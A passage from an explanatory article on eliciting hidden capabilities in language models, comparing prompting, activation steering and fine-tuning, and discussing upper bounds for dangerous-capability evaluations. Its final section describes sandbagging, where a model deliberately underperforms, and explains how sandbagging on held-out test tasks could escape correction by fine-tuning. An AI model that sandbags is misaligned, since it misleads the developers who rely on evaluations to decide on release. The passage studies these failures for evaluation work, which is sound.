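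Steering can also do far worse than an ordinary prompt. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two methods on 50 behaviours. These are the average scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B on four types of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | 69.4 | 71.3 |
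| Types of character, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering struggles to add knowledge that isn't already active in the context. The model they steered imitated public figures well when prompted, so it had the knowledge, but steering failed to draw it out. A tester who relied on steering alone would have underestimated the model. This is the reverse of the women-with-hats result, where latent interventions worked and ordinary prompts didn't.

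In some cases, steering did bring out much more than prompting. It raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, by over 60 points. But hallucination is a tendency rather than a skill. Strong steering also often damages the answers. Coherence fell from about 88 with prompting to 49 with steering. A steered model might therefore fail a long research task because the steering made it incoherent, even if it had every ability it needed.

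It would help to know in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation ($r = -0.045$) between a vector's success and how far apart its positive and negative examples were. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong one ($r = 0.76$) across six models and 38 datasets, using the ratio

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

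The vector $\mu$ is the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative examples. The ratio divides by a measure of how widely the activations vary within each group, because two groups can have distant averages and still overlap a great deal.

That could explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also measured success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai recorded how steadily steering shifted a model's preference between two given answers, while Bas and Novak had another model score free text. Bas and Novak also describe their measure of separation inconsistently, as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. The newer result is more convincing for multiple-choice questions, but it provides little evidence about long tasks, where a shift towards a preferred answer may come with a loss of coherence.

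### What a failure tells the tester

| Method | What it requires | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and formatting | little money and no access to the weights | little, since another format may do several times better |
| Repeated sampling | many attempts and a way to recognize success | the success rate is probably below a known limit, for that prompt |
| Steering | access to activations, contrasting examples and a search over strengths | very little, since steering can fail where prompts succeed |
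| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | access to training and someone who can do the task well | fairly good evidence against an easily recovered ability, if the demonstrations are good |
| Reinforcement learning | a great many attempts and a reliable grader | little, if the model never succeeded at the start |

When several methods fail to elicit a capability, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than any single failure, especially if the methods fail for different reasons. For most tests of large models, though, steering seems a poor first choice. Better prompts and formats need fewer resources and have produced large gains, and fine-tuning has the best record of recovering known abilities. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models and closed much of the gap with reasoning models on maths problems, but they needed an already trained reasoning model to guide the steering.

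### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation might raise it. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. To get this bound, a developer chooses the measure, builds a similar but safer task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real risk. The circle study is mainly relevant to the elicitation step. If that step misses an ability, the final estimate will be too low even if the developer does the other steps carefully.

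Redwood Research suggests making the problem manageable by asking what particular people could get the model to do. A developer can hire a team with more skill and time than the likely misusers and see what it achieves. If the team fails, that is evidence that weaker attackers will fail too, though the model may still have the ability. This sets a limit on elicitation effort, much as one can limit which interventions count towards a capability. The developer has to repeat the test as methods improve, but can't do that usefully once the weights are public, because no team can match the whole research community.

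The budget should also reflect the access people have. Someone who can only send prompts can't add a direction to the model's activations, so they can't use an ability that only latent interventions reveal. The ability still matters if the weights are public or the developer plans more training, because ordinary prompts may later elicit it, as they did in some of the circle runs.

Developers had recognized at least part of this problem by 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues note that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning when evaluating dangerous capabilities. They also point out a weakness in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. In their experiments, imperfect demonstrations often recovered only part of a known ability, so such tests could underestimate the newer model.

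Testing during pretraining is less developed. Qin and colleagues write that developers use agent tasks almost exclusively after post-training and otherwise rely on fixed questions or on the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. In the last third of their model's third training stage, the average score on conventional tests rose by 0.09 points, while the success rate on software problems rose by 4.35. A developer who watched only the conventional scores would have missed most of that improvement.

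### Abilities that a model withholds

A model could also do badly on a test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The circle study provides no evidence about sandbagging, because its models were trained only to predict noise and nothing in that training rewarded behaving differently under test. Their ability was hidden because the ordinary input was poorly connected to it, or because their response to colour was still weak.

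A stronger or clearer request can make up for a poor connection, as overprompting did, but it may not affect a model that is sandbagging. Fine-tuning can help with both problems, but Redwood Research argues that it removes sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalizes it for doing so. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case training would never directly correct the behaviour.

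It can be hard to tell from a low score which problem a model has. Redwood Research suggests looking for models that fall below the trend set by earlier ones, but a poorly connected ability could cause the same shortfall. Changing the input format is an easy early check. If the score then rises as much as it did for Qwen3.5-35B, a poor connection is probably enough to explain the original failure.
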